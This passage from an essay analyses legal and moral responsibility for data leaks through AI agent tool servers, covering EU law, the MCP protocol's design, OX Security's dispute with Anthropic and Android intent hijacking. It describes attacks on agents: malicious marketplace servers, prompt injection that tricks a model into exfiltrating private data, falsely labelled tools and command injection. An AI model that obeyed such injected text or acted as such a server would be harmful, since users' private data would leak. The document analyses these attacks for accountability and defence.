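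Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) says these duties extend to products that were already on the market. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that they continue after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for problems, but the 24-hour reporting period can begin with a customer's complaint as well as with their own discovery. If the plumbing firm wrote to ask why a stranger had its invoices, the supplier might have 24 hours to send its warning.

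The reporting duties are most useful after an attacker takes over an intermediary, because an honest supplier may learn of the intrusion long before its users do. A deceitful supplier will not report itself, though it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Reporting does not by itself increase a supplier's liability, but a supplier that knew about the problem and kept quiet will find it hard to present itself later as a victim.

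The Act covers software that a supplier puts on the market and the remote services such software needs to work. A tool server that runs only on the supplier's machines may count as a pure service, which the Act does not cover.

### Free and open-source tool servers

Many tool servers are free and open-source software, which anyone may read, use, change and redistribute. All three laws make exceptions for such software, but the exceptions differ in scope.

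The European Union's liability directive does not apply to open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Posting code on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial, but charging a price does, as does requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer's code into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

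A developer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act likewise depend on whether the developer makes money from the software. Selling technical support for more than it costs can make the supply commercial, whereas accepting donations without seeking a profit does not. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over the components they integrate, including free ones. The Act also sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy and have some reporting duties, but authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act.

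Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the exemption depends instead on the licence. Suppliers that make tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the written agreement. A company that publishes an open-source email server and sells support for it at a profit could therefore be exempt from the agreement and still be a manufacturer under the other two laws.

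### What contract terms can change

Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for other companies' services, and a host's maker can do the same for tool servers that users connect. Such a clause mainly affects the dispute between the host's maker and the deployer. If the plumbing firm had agreed to connect outside servers at its own risk, that agreement would weaken its claim against the host's maker but not its claim against the supplier.

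The firm's customers did not agree to this clause or to any cap on liability in the supplier's terms. Where the liability directive applies, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. This protection covers only the people the directive compensates. The firm is a business with business losses, so the cap could still bind it.

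Contracts can also protect small suppliers. A manufacturer that builds a very small company's software into its product may agree not to recover compensation from that company. The injured person can still sue either company. The European Union allows such waivers to support innovation by small software companies, and they make sense when the larger company has chosen and checked the component. An agent that picks a server at run time has usually not checked it.

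### Suppliers who cannot or should not pay

The customer who tries to claim from the email server's supplier may find only a username. Deceitful suppliers have the most reason to hide, so holding the supplier responsible tends to work worst when the supplier is most clearly to blame. The liability directive's time limits help slightly if somebody later identifies the supplier. The three years for bringing a claim begin only when the injured person knows, or should know, whom to sue, although the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

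If a manufacturer is outside the EU, EU law also makes the importer liable, along with any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. This works well for boilers, because somebody has to bring them into the EU, whereas an agent can call a server on another continent with no importer involved. If there is no importer or representative, liability can pass to a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching, but software needs none of these.

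A distributor can also become liable if the injured person cannot identify a liable company in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets neither name within a month. The same applies to some online platforms, but only if consumers can buy from traders there and the platform gives the average consumer the impression that it provides or controls the product. A marketplace that clearly labels each server with an outside supplier's name may therefore avoid liability. Where the rule applies, marketplaces have a good reason to identify their suppliers before listing them.

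If the supplier is insolvent, the victim can collect full compensation from any other company liable for the same damage. If nobody can pay, EU countries may set up compensation schemes, but they don't have to.

A marketplace could require every supplier to carry insurance, which would protect victims of a careless supplier that went bankrupt. This would do less for victims of deceit, because insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. It would also shut out suppliers who can't afford the premiums. The deployer could buy its own insurance against bad suppliers, but it would then be paying for risks the suppliers created.

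Holding suppliers responsible may be unfair to unpaid volunteers. Someone who publishes a small email server for free never asked a plumbing firm to depend on it, and earns no income from it to buy insurance. If volunteers had to pay for every mistake, many would probably stop publishing, and outsiders would have less code to inspect. Being unpaid is no excuse for deceit and a poor excuse for hiding a known flaw, but it seems a reasonable defence against strict liability for honest errors.

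The usual reply is that a company that profits from the volunteer's code should check it and pay for its defects. When the intermediary is chosen at run time, there may be no such company. If a user connects a volunteer's server to a host that merely allows such connections, the volunteer is exempt from the liability directive and the host's maker has probably not consented to the component. A person harmed by the server might then have no manufacturer to claim from, and would have to seek compensation from the deployer or from whoever listed or selected the server.

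## The view that whoever designs or runs the routing is responsible

The host searched a marketplace for an email server and offered one to the bookkeeper at the plumbing firm, who hadn't gone looking for it. People who hold this view therefore think the host's maker, the marketplace's operator and the protocol's designers should be held responsible for the leak to the extent that their decisions made it possible, even though none of them copied an invoice.

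People who hold this view argue partly that whoever designs or runs the routing controls which servers can be considered for a request. A stranger can offer the bookkeeper an email server only if a marketplace accepts listings from strangers and a host searches that marketplace. The people who design or run a resolver also set its defaults, such as whether the software asks before connecting to a new server and what it does when two tools share a name. Users and programmers often keep these defaults, sometimes without knowing they have a choice, so the defaults can decide the outcome.

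The strongest argument for this view is that whoever designs the routing can fix a problem for all its users at once. Suppose ten thousand small firms use a host that connects to servers without checking who publishes them. Each firm could learn about the danger and take its own precautions, or the host's maker could change one setting and protect them all, including firms that had never heard of the problem.

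### How much control each resolver has

Operating systems have the most control. Android itself delivers intents, the requests one app sends to another, so Google can make an unsafe kind of request fail instead of only advising against it, as it did with one way of reaching background services.

A registry controls entry, names and removal, but it takes no part in a call once somebody has installed a server. Its operator decides how strictly to vet submissions. The security company OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that it submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces and nine accepted it. Muncaster (2026), in *AI Autopsy*, reports that OX recommends GitHub's registry because it vets every upload.

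A host has a great deal of control over the connection but very little over the server at the other end. Under the Model Context Protocol, the host opens and closes connections, enforces security policies and handles the user's decisions about access.

The host also has the full list of connected tools, which matters because some dangers arise only when tools are combined. The programmer Simon Willison calls one of these the "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, such as email, reads text from untrusted sources and can send messages to the outside world. Someone who controls some of that text may be able to trick the model into sending the private data out. In their March post on tool labels, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol describe this risk as "a property of the session, not of any single server". They add that most hosts treat installation as the sign of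 trust and draw no further distinctions.

The language model's developer can train it to be wary of suspicious tool descriptions but can't predict which tool it will pick.

Protocol designers are absent when a call happens. They write the rules and publish official software kits that programmers build into hosts and servers. Much of their influence comes from the kits' default settings, and that influence is large. By Anthropic's count, monthly downloads of the kits grew fourfold between the start of 2026 and late July. The designers can also change the rules, and in July they made what Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the largest revision since launch. But a new version protects people only after hosts and servers adopt it, which the designers can't force them to do.

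### What the protocol's designers leave to others

The designers' position has hardly changed since the launch. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), told hosts to obtain a user's explicit consent before calling any tool. It warned that tools amount to "arbitrary code execution", meaning that a tool can run whatever its author wrote. It acknowledged that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and asked implementers to build the consent screens and access controls themselves. The acknowledgement appears in the same words in the draft of the July 2026 revision, alongside the principle that users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it.

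These duties are weaker than they look. The specification gives words such as "must" their formal, binding sense only when they are in capital letters. The sentence about consent uses a lower-case "must", and the list of things for implementers to build comes under "SHOULD", which marks a recommendation. Model Context Protocol also lets implementers decide what form any interaction with the user takes. A host that calls tools without asking anybody therefore seems to comply with the protocol.

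The designers are largely right that a protocol can't enforce consent, since a host that never asked the user can still send a message stating that the user agreed. But they could still require fresh approval whenever a tool's description changes, certify only hosts that pass a test of their consent screens, or build the request for consent into the official development kits. A dishonest programmer could get around all of these measures, but one who was just in a hurry probably wouldn't bother.

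### Labels that suppliers write about their own tools

A server's author can attach labels called tool annotations to a tool, which are meant to help hosts decide when to ask the user for approval. Four of them are yes-or-no hints about whether the tool changes anything, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a label is missing, the host is supposed to assume the worst. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol admit that many servers come without labels and that hosts vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

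When the maintainers first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a label "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the designers let each client decide how much weight to give a label.

The maintainers acknowledge that a server can label a tool as read-only "and delete your files anyway". They think a proposed label that is useful only when true is a contract rather than a hint, and belongs in the systems that control permissions or run the tools. For a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, they direct implementers to network controls or to a sandbox, which limits a program's access to what it needs.

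A false label is good evidence against the supplier who wrote it. But if a host skipped its confirmation screen because a stranger's server was labelled read-only, the host's maker also made a mistake, since relying on such a label is against the rules. The designers are less open to blame because they chose cautious assumptions and published the warning. In July, their discussion group on annotations still listed basic matters as open questions, including how labels should interact with trust and human approval (Model Context Protocol).

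### OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic, which created the protocol, disagreed publicly about a default in the protocol's official kits. Some tool servers run on the user's machine. The host starts such a server by running a command, and the two programs then exchange messages directly, an arrangement called the stdio transport. OX objected that the kits run the command they receive without checking that it starts a genuine tool server. If an application built on the kits lets an outsider influence the command, the outsider may be able to take control of the machine.

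OX Security called the vulnerability "an architectural design decision" that programmers inherit unknowingly, not "a traditional coding error". Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable.

They had contacted Anthropic on 7 January. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by a harsh critic of Anthropic, reproduces the reply. Anthropic called the behaviour "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain, whose software many programmers use to build agents, also held "the application author" responsible for checking inputs.

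ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another statement from Anthropic, which rejected the report of a vulnerability because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". This reason seems to concern attacks that alter a settings file on a user's machine. It applies less well to the attacks on public servers, where an outsider may not need anyone's approval.

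Anthropic later advised caution with servers of this kind but did not change the design. OX's researchers objected publicly that "developers are not security engineers". SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* quotes their complaint that the protocol "places the entire burden of security on the downstream developer". They had asked for kits that run only programs declared in advance, block risky commands by default, and require programmers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands that can vary. They also wanted marketplaces to require signed security statements from verified developers.

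The figure of 200,000 is an estimate of exposure, not a count of victims. OX sells protection against the problem and advertised it in the same statement. Its tests on the six platforms are stronger evidence because they show that companies had built on the default unsafely.

Whether the default is a flaw depends on what one expects of it. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the problem "looks more like an application-level input validation failure" than a fault in the protocol, meaning that the applications should have checked what outsiders gave them. This seems right, though incomplete. The local transport exists to start programs, and a user who runs a malicious program has already lost control of it, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* points out. The policy warns that the transport "is not a sandbox" and makes deployers responsible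 for any isolation they want.

But Curran also thought that Anthropic's position leaves the repair to thousands of separate projects, so mistakes will persist for years. OX's tests provide some evidence for this. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had added its own filter, and OX got past it. GitHub's installation was an exception, so a careful implementer can do better, but GitHub has far more security staff than most.

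A change to the kits would have protected each project only once it adopted the new version, not instantly, as OX suggested. It might also have broken software that relied on the old behaviour. The "dangerous mode" is the hardest of OX's proposals to reject on these grounds, because programmers who needed the old behaviour could have turned it back on. It would also have made blame easier to assign, because someone would have had to switch the protection off.

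### What the NSA found missing

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on protecting government computers, examined the protocol more broadly a month later. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), an information sheet for organisations that use MCP, criticises the protocol's "flexible and underspecified design" and warns that its spread has outpaced its security. The table lists the main gaps beside the closest advice in the sheet.

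| What the protocol lacked | What adopters or developers should do |
|---|---|
| A required link between a session and somebody's identity | Check a tool's origin or authorisation before relying on automatic discovery |
| A way to exchange permissions based on each party's role | Separate tools and data by sensitivity, and deny each server any access it does not need |
| Fresh approval when a connected server changes | Run servers locally where possible, and keep an inventory of versions |
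| Its own protection against altered or repeated messages | Add signatures and expiry times to messages |
| Detailed requirements for audit logs | Record every call, with its inputs and the identities involved |

The NSA also found that there were no required rules for expiring or cancelling access tokens, which let a client use a server. It reported that some software picks tools by name from public registries, so an attacker can substitute a tool with a similar name.

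Most of the faults are in the protocol or in what it leaves optional, yet the NSA asks adopters and developers to do most of the work of addressing them. It tells organisations to "move beyond the suggestions mentioned in the protocol" and add their own controls. This doesn't mean it blames them, since an agency that advises the military and its contractors has to say what they can do now with the existing protocol. The sheet also says the risks need changes that begin with the protocol's design, and NSA (2026), which announced the sheet on 20 May, called for continued work by implementers, researchers and standards organisations.

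A defence contractor can follow this advice, but the plumbing firm can't realistically filter its outgoing traffic, sign messages or review the code of an email server. Firms of that size will be protected only if the host provides the protection. This is perhaps the best evidence in the sheet for holding whoever designs or runs the routing responsible.

Since then, the July revision has tightened authorisation, and the security group at Model Context Protocol has taken on the question of how a server can prove its identity before a client uses it. The security company Akamai found that the revision removes protocol-level session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over somebody else's session, but creates new risks by leaving applications to keep track of work in progress. Tool authors, for example, have to secure the identifiers that their servers issue for things such as shopping baskets.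 The designers had good technical reasons for the change, but they were also deciding who has to guard against these risks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which houses the protocol, acknowledges that the design "puts more responsibility on tool authors".

### General-purpose infrastructure and its defaults

The main objection is that people who build something for everyone shouldn't have to answer for everything done with it. A postal service doesn't compensate everyone a fraudster cheats by mail. MCP's designers publish their rules for free, don't know who uses them, and could not have refused the plumbing firm's email server. If they had to pay for each harmful call, companies might keep their protocols private and admit only approved partners. Small suppliers would then lose the access they get from an open protocol.

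Users also want different things from the same infrastructure, so a default that suits one group will annoy another. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the software instead, while large companies want more labels than exist.

This is a strong reply to anyone who would hold the designers liable for everything users do. Most critics of the routing want designers to answer only for their own choices, much as a road authority may have to answer for a sign that sends drivers the wrong way but not for reckless driving. Somebody chose each default over the alternatives, and when software is this widely used, its designers can predict that many people will keep the default. GitHub offers a read-only mode that prevents its tools from changing anything, but only about 17% of users turn it on.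 Some of the rest need to make changes, but others have probably never looked at the setting.

On this narrower view, designers are responsible for a default if they could foresee the harm, had a better option with acceptable drawbacks, and kept the default anyway. Foresight is the easiest of these to show, because the specification has included warnings since 2024 and OX described its concern to Anthropic months before publishing it. But the warnings also count in the designers' favor, because implementers could learn from them what remained to be done.

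The main disagreement is over whether a better option exists. There may be none for consent, since no message can prove that a host asked for it. Message signatures probably do have a better option, since modern libraries, according to the NSA, already provide what developers need. OX's "dangerous mode" falls between these two cases, and without a trial nobody knows how much existing software it would have broken.

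A critic who wins this argument must still decide whom to hold responsible. Anthropic created the protocol but donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had therefore already given the protocol away when OX complained to it, although it did answer the complaint. Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic all take part in the group on annotations and build both hosts and servers. They know the problems well, but they would also bear much of the cost of stricter rules. Product law may offer little help against any of them as designers. The European Union's liability directive covers software but not information as such, so it probably doesn't cover a written specification.

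For the leaked invoices, the case is strongest against the host's maker. The maker chose to search the marketplace, decided what to tell the bookkeeper about the server, and could have excluded unchecked suppliers. The case against the marketplace is nearly as strong if it presented its listings as vetted, and much weaker if it didn't.

The protocol's designers are much less responsible. A confirmation screen would not have revealed the copying. Requiring approval after changes might have stopped an intruder who altered the tool's description, but not one who altered only the code behind it. To find out which had happened, the firm would need to know what the server offered when the bookkeeper accepted it and what had changed by the time the copying began.

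## The view that responsibility is shared and depends on records

The plumbing firm knows that a stranger has its invoices, but not whether deceit, an intrusion or a mistake caused the leak. A rule that assigns responsibility before anyone knows the cause will sometimes assign it to the wrong party, or to only one of several responsible parties. People who think responsibility is shared would rather establish what each party did and divide the blame accordingly.

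People who hold this view start from the number of separate decisions behind the leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that accidents involving computers seldom result from a single error, and that tracing them usually leads to many different causes. Attributing the leak to the supplier alone, or to the firm alone, leaves out other decisions that made it possible.

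How much each decision should count depends on how it was made. A marketplace that listed the server after an honest check deserves less blame than one that ignored three complaints about it, even though the customers suffer the same leak. Nobody can tell these cases apart without the marketplace's records, so dividing responsibility fairly requires evidence as well as rules.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and did so voluntarily.

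If only the organisation is to blame, its members are all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, illustrates the problem with the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and it reported a failure to share information without identifying who had failed to share it. Its report therefore did not show which jobs to redesign to prevent a repetition.

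Thompson thinks investigators can often assign responsibility more easily by describing the outcome more narrowly. They may well find who skipped a safety precaution, even if they may never find one person who caused an entire oil spill. Ignorance is also a weak excuse when a kind of failure is so common that any competent official should expect it. The marketplace's staff could have predicted that some supplier would copy invoices, even though they could not have predicted which one.

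Even so, the faults that investigators find may seem too small for the disaster. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers who must watch for structural defects and correct them or recommend changes. This names somebody in advance, but the overseer answers only for that duty, not for everything that goes wrong.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in 1996 and later revisited it with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). In a software company, no single person makes every decision. Different teams write different parts of a program and add code from outside. The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable, and on hardware whose faults can be hard to distinguish from faults in the code.

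Machine learning adds to the people who may share responsibility, because a company may build its product on a model that another company trained without a specific use in mind. If the product harms someone, the model's developer may be partly to blame for not specifying what the model was suitable for. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

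### The person closest to the failure

When many people contribute to a failure, the blame may still fall on one of them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. An essay on AIhub explains that a moral crumple zone absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system, and that this shields the technology and the companies behind it.

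The host probably has a record of the bookkeeper accepting the email server, but not of the marketplace's decision to list the server without checking it. An investigator who relied on the host's log would find only one human decision there, the bookkeeper's, and might well blame the leak on it. Partial records can therefore make the division of blame less fair, particularly if the companies involved decide what to record.

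The essay on AIhub adds that Elish's idea doesn't cover what happens before a failure. The same person often spends months correcting the system's mistakes, and others credit the AI for being reliable. If the bookkeeper had been fixing wrong addresses every month, a log of only failures would omit that work.

### Supply chains that change from one run to the next

Thompson's officials all belonged to one government. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that most work on accountability still focuses on a single organisation, whereas AI products now often depend on several companies that pass data to one another. Each company relies on the others, and typically none controls the whole chain.

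The chain may also differ each time it runs. In one of their examples, a service detects a face in a video and passes it to a second, which identifies the person. The result may then go to a third, which raises an alert. If the video contains no face, the other two services are not used. So sometimes nobody can say who was involved until the chain has finished. This is a good reason not to name one responsible party in advance, and it applies even more strongly to agents, whose tools nobody may have chosen beforehand.

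Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but may know nothing about anyone further along. The plumbing firm can find out the email server's name, for example, but probably not which other companies' services the server uses. The horizon also makes it harder to keep good records, because a company can't be sure what to record if it doesn't know whom it may have to answer to.

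Responsibility can be shared unequally. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some companies provide only background services that make no real difference to the outcome, while others largely determine it. They are most concerned about the big cloud providers, which need any one customer much less than the customer needs them and so can impose contracts that preserve their control and disclaim responsibility for what happens. If courts divided responsibility according to the contracts, they would favour the companies with the power to set the terms.

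Cobbe and colleagues want responsibility to follow what each company did, but they do not propose a way to measure it. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability. If each party's contribution is so hard to work out, it may be better to make one party pay without trying to divide responsibility. People who favour dividing it therefore need to show that somebody can measure each party's contribution.

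### A proposal to calculate each party's share

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a method based on provenance, a record of where an action came from and which components it passed through. They argue that no current software for building agents produces good enough provenance to assign responsibility.

Their method starts with a description of the harm, a step-by-step record of what the agents did, and a list of the parties with the components each one built, deployed or maintained. A causal attribution function then compares two probabilities for each party:

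contribution = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, if the party's relevant decisions had been removed)

Suppose the leak was certain given what happened, but its chance would still have been 40% if the marketplace had not listed the server, because the host might have found it elsewhere. The marketplace's contribution is then 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

Under this method, responsibility also depends on whether a reasonably informed party in the same role should have foreseen the harm, so nobody can escape it by keeping poor documentation. Parties that could not have foreseen the harm get no share, however much they contributed, and the rest get shares in proportion to their contributions. If the supplier's contribution is 1, the marketplace's 0.6 and the host's maker's 0.4, and all three could have foreseen the leak, their shares are in the ratio 5:3:2. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions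 such as regulators and standards bodies, provided they could have closed the gap and failed to.

Hu and colleagues use the term "responsibility tensor" for a three-way table with an entry between 0 and 1 for each combination of a party, a harm and a kind of responsibility, such as legal, moral or professional. Each kind has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, if the legal and professional kinds each have a weight of 0.5 and the marketplace's entries for them are 0.2 and 0.4, its overall share is 0.3.

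The formulas fix the ratio between the parties but not the share that goes to institutions, so they do not produce a unique answer. In the example, the conditions allow the three companies to bear 50%, 30% and 20% of the responsibility, or 25%, 15% and 10% with the other half going to institutions.

Nobody has measured the contributions. Hu and colleagues call the function "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity". They suggest that investigators could approximate it by replaying a run with one component changed, but accept that people would still have to judge what was foreseeable and choose the weights. They think arguing over the weights is healthy because it brings the value judgements into the open.

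Their experiments test only whether monitoring programs can predict, as a run unfolds, that an agent is about to fail. The researchers trained the monitors on records of agents working on four benchmarks, which included browsing websites and serving customers. The monitors did much better than chance, and better than a language model with no training for the job. This is evidence that partial records contain warning signs, but not that they reveal who caused a failure, since the experiments did not measure any party's contribution. The monitors might also have missed the leak at the plumbing firm, because the agent succeeded at its task and every customer received the right invoice.

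Hu and colleagues assign responsibility in one example, in which an agent makes a poor search and later leaves the site it was supposed to use. They attribute the poor search to the developer of a skill, who should have specified where to look, and the departure to the platform's operator, who should have restricted where the agent could go. Both judgements are plausible, but the researchers made them by hand and put no numbers in the table.

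### When either of two faults was enough

The causal attribution function also has trouble with harms that had more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the firm had connected a second server, from another supplier, to turn its invoices into PDFs, and both servers sent copies to the same stranger. Without the email server, the stranger would still have received every invoice from the PDF server, so the email server's contribution is 1 − 1 = 0. The PDF server's contribution is 0 for the same reason. By this calculation neither supplier is responsible, although each one's server leaked every invoice.

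*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that party. A party that did not cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1.

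In the two-server case, the leak would have depended on the email server if the PDF server had worked properly, and vice versa. One other change is enough for each server, so k is 1 and each server's score is 1/2.

Now suppose there was only the email server. The marketplace could have inspected its code, the host's maker could have blocked unknown suppliers, and the firm could have paid a technician to test the server, but none of them did. Any one of these checks would have prevented the leak without any other change, so k is 0 and all three parties score 1. The supplier also scores 1, because the leak would not have happened if its server had not copied the mail.

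Some evidence suggests that these scores match how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the participants' answers better than a test of whether the result would have changed without a given player.

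The scores depend on which events the investigator includes and how the investigator assumes they affect one another. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, points out that no one can identify smoking as the cause of a patient's lung cancer using a model with no variable for smoking. Similarly, an investigator who left out the marketplace's checks could not assign the marketplace any responsibility for failing to make them.

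More detail can also change a score. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. If the investigator knows only that both threw accurately, each scores 1/2. If the investigator also knows whose rock hit the bottle, Billy scores 0. Disputes are then about which model is right, which Halpern considers an advantage because lawyers already argue about this. They will often need good records to settle such disputes.

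A separate measure, the degree of blame, depends on what a party knew. It is the average of the scores the party would get in each situation it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. Suppose the bookkeeper reasonably thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that an unknown server would copy the mail. The bookkeeper would score 1 for accepting the server if it copied the mail and 0 otherwise, so its degree of blame is 1/50. A supplier who built the server to steal invoices and was sure it would work has a degree of blame of 1. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what a party should have known than what it did know.

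### Why the scores do not divide damages

Where three checks failed, the supplier and the other three parties have a combined score of 4. If each paid the customer's loss multiplied by their score, the customer would receive four times the loss. Dividing every score by four would correct the total, but a supplier who planned the theft would then pay 25%, the same as a firm that neglected to hire a technician.

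Chockler and Halpern did not design their measure for this. They deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person leaves 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold only 999, and another leaves 100 pounds, the porch collapses and both people get the same score.

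They use the bottle to show how the law differs. It belongs to Ned, is worth $100, and breaks when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit it at once. If either rock alone would have broken it, Suzy and Billy each score 1/2, and it seems natural for each to pay $50. If it took both rocks, each scores 1, but the bottle is still worth only $100. American courts often hold that a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because someone else also caused the injury. Under that rule, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

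### Whether sharing responsibility lets everyone escape

Critics fear that if responsibility is shared, nobody will pay for the harm. The plumbing firm's customers would face several companies, each blaming the others and holding records that the customers can't see. The customers might reasonably prefer a rule that simply made the firm responsible.

Ned can recover everything from Suzy under a rule called joint and several liability, which California generally applies to economic losses. The rule addresses much of this worry because the amount the victim receives doesn't depend on how the wrongdoers split the cost.

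Suppose a customer loses $1,000, and a court finds the supplier 60% at fault, the host's maker 25% and the marketplace 15%. The supplier has disappeared. If each company owes only its own share, the customer gets $400. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the whole $1,000 from the host's maker, which can then claim at least $150 from the marketplace. In some places, the two companies would also split the supplier's $600 in proportion to their own fault, so the host's maker would pay $625 in total and the marketplace $375.

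Under this arrangement, the customer still has to show that at least one company is liable, but does not have to work out each company's share. The companies have to do that, and they are better able to keep logs and to demand them from one another. A company that can't show what the others did may have to bear most of the cost, so it has a good reason to keep records before anything goes wrong.

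The rule can be harsh, since a company that was only slightly at fault may have to pay for one that was mostly at fault but has no money. Many US states, including California, have restricted it for this reason. The rule also doesn't make a company liable just for being part of the chain. Where liability depends on fault, the customer may have nobody to collect from if the supplier has vanished and everyone else took reasonable care. Each remaining company therefore has an incentive to argue that it could not have known which component would answer the request, or what that component would do.

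## Whether the sender can know who will answer: phone apps

Android phones offer the longest record for checking a company's claim that it could not have known which component would answer a request. Android apps have sent requests to unnamed recipients since the first phones went on sale in 2008. Security researchers call it intent hijacking when an app that the sender did not have in mind receives such a request. The company's excuse is good only if the sender had no way to control who would answer. Android apps sometimes lack that control and sometimes have it but don't use it, and both can happen within a single app.

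### How Android matches requests to apps

An implicit intent can specify an action, such as viewing or editing; a kind of data, such as an image; and a category, which adds detail about the action. A component qualifies if the list of what it accepts covers everything in the request, even if the list also includes other things. For example, a photo editor would list the edit action and image files, and Android would then consider it for any request from another app to edit an image.

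Nobody checks these lists, and Chin and colleagues stressed that they "are not a security mechanism". The openness was deliberate. The Android Open Source Project's rules for phone makers, in *3.2. Soft API Compatibility*, require them to let third-party apps take over each of the common operations, except those for the phone's settings. A phone maker therefore can't reserve web browsing for its own browser. The rule lets people replace a poor map app with a better one, but it also lets a bad app offer to handle the same operations.

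In 2011, when several apps matched a request on Android, the user got a menu only if the request was for an activity, meaning a screen that the user sees. If the request was for a service, Android chose one at random. A broadcast is a message to many apps at once, so Android usually didn't have to choose. But some broadcasts went to one app after another, in order of a priority that each app set for itself, and any app that received the message could stop it from going further.

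The menu gave the user some protection against a malicious activity. Chin and colleagues noted that an app could get around it by having a confusing name, or by being useful enough that the user made it the default and never saw the menu again. In their example, a charity app's donation button asks another app to collect the payment details. If the wrong app answered, it could show a convincing payment form, because nothing on an Android screen identified the running app.

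### The 2011 survey

To find out how often developers left such openings, Chin and colleagues wrote ComDroid, a program that checks an app's compiled code for messages that other apps might intercept and components that other apps might reach. They ran it on 100 popular apps from Google's store, 50 paid and 50 free. ComDroid flagged 1,013 messages and 401 components. On average, about 40% of an app's intents were implicit.

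These warnings do not prove that an app was vulnerable, because the developer may have wanted an implicit intent, and the intent may contain nothing worth stealing. In 97 of the 100 apps, at least one request to open a screen could have gone to the wrong app. On average, though, only 27.7% of such requests carried this risk, so developers were already naming the recipient in most cases.

The researchers next picked 20 of the apps at random and checked all 181 of their warnings by hand. They found 34 vulnerabilities in 12 apps, and 16 programming mistakes that did no harm. They could not classify another 25 warnings without knowing what the developer had intended. Most of the rest were real openings that an attacker could use only to annoy somebody, such as by turning on the phone's flashlight.

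Only 19 of the 34 vulnerabilities involved messages that the wrong app could receive, and 14 of those also depended on tricking the user. In the other 15, an app accepted messages without checking who had sent them. The survey counted vulnerabilities rather than thefts, so it doesn't measure how many people lost anything.

Its most useful finding is that the problem often arose because developers used the name of an operation as if it were an address. A programmer who wanted one part of an app to send a message to another part would invent an operation, put the app's own name at the front, and send an implicit intent asking for it. The name looked private, but any other app could list the same operation. When developers listed the operation for the receiving component, Android also opened that component to every app on the phone, which many of them seem to have missed.

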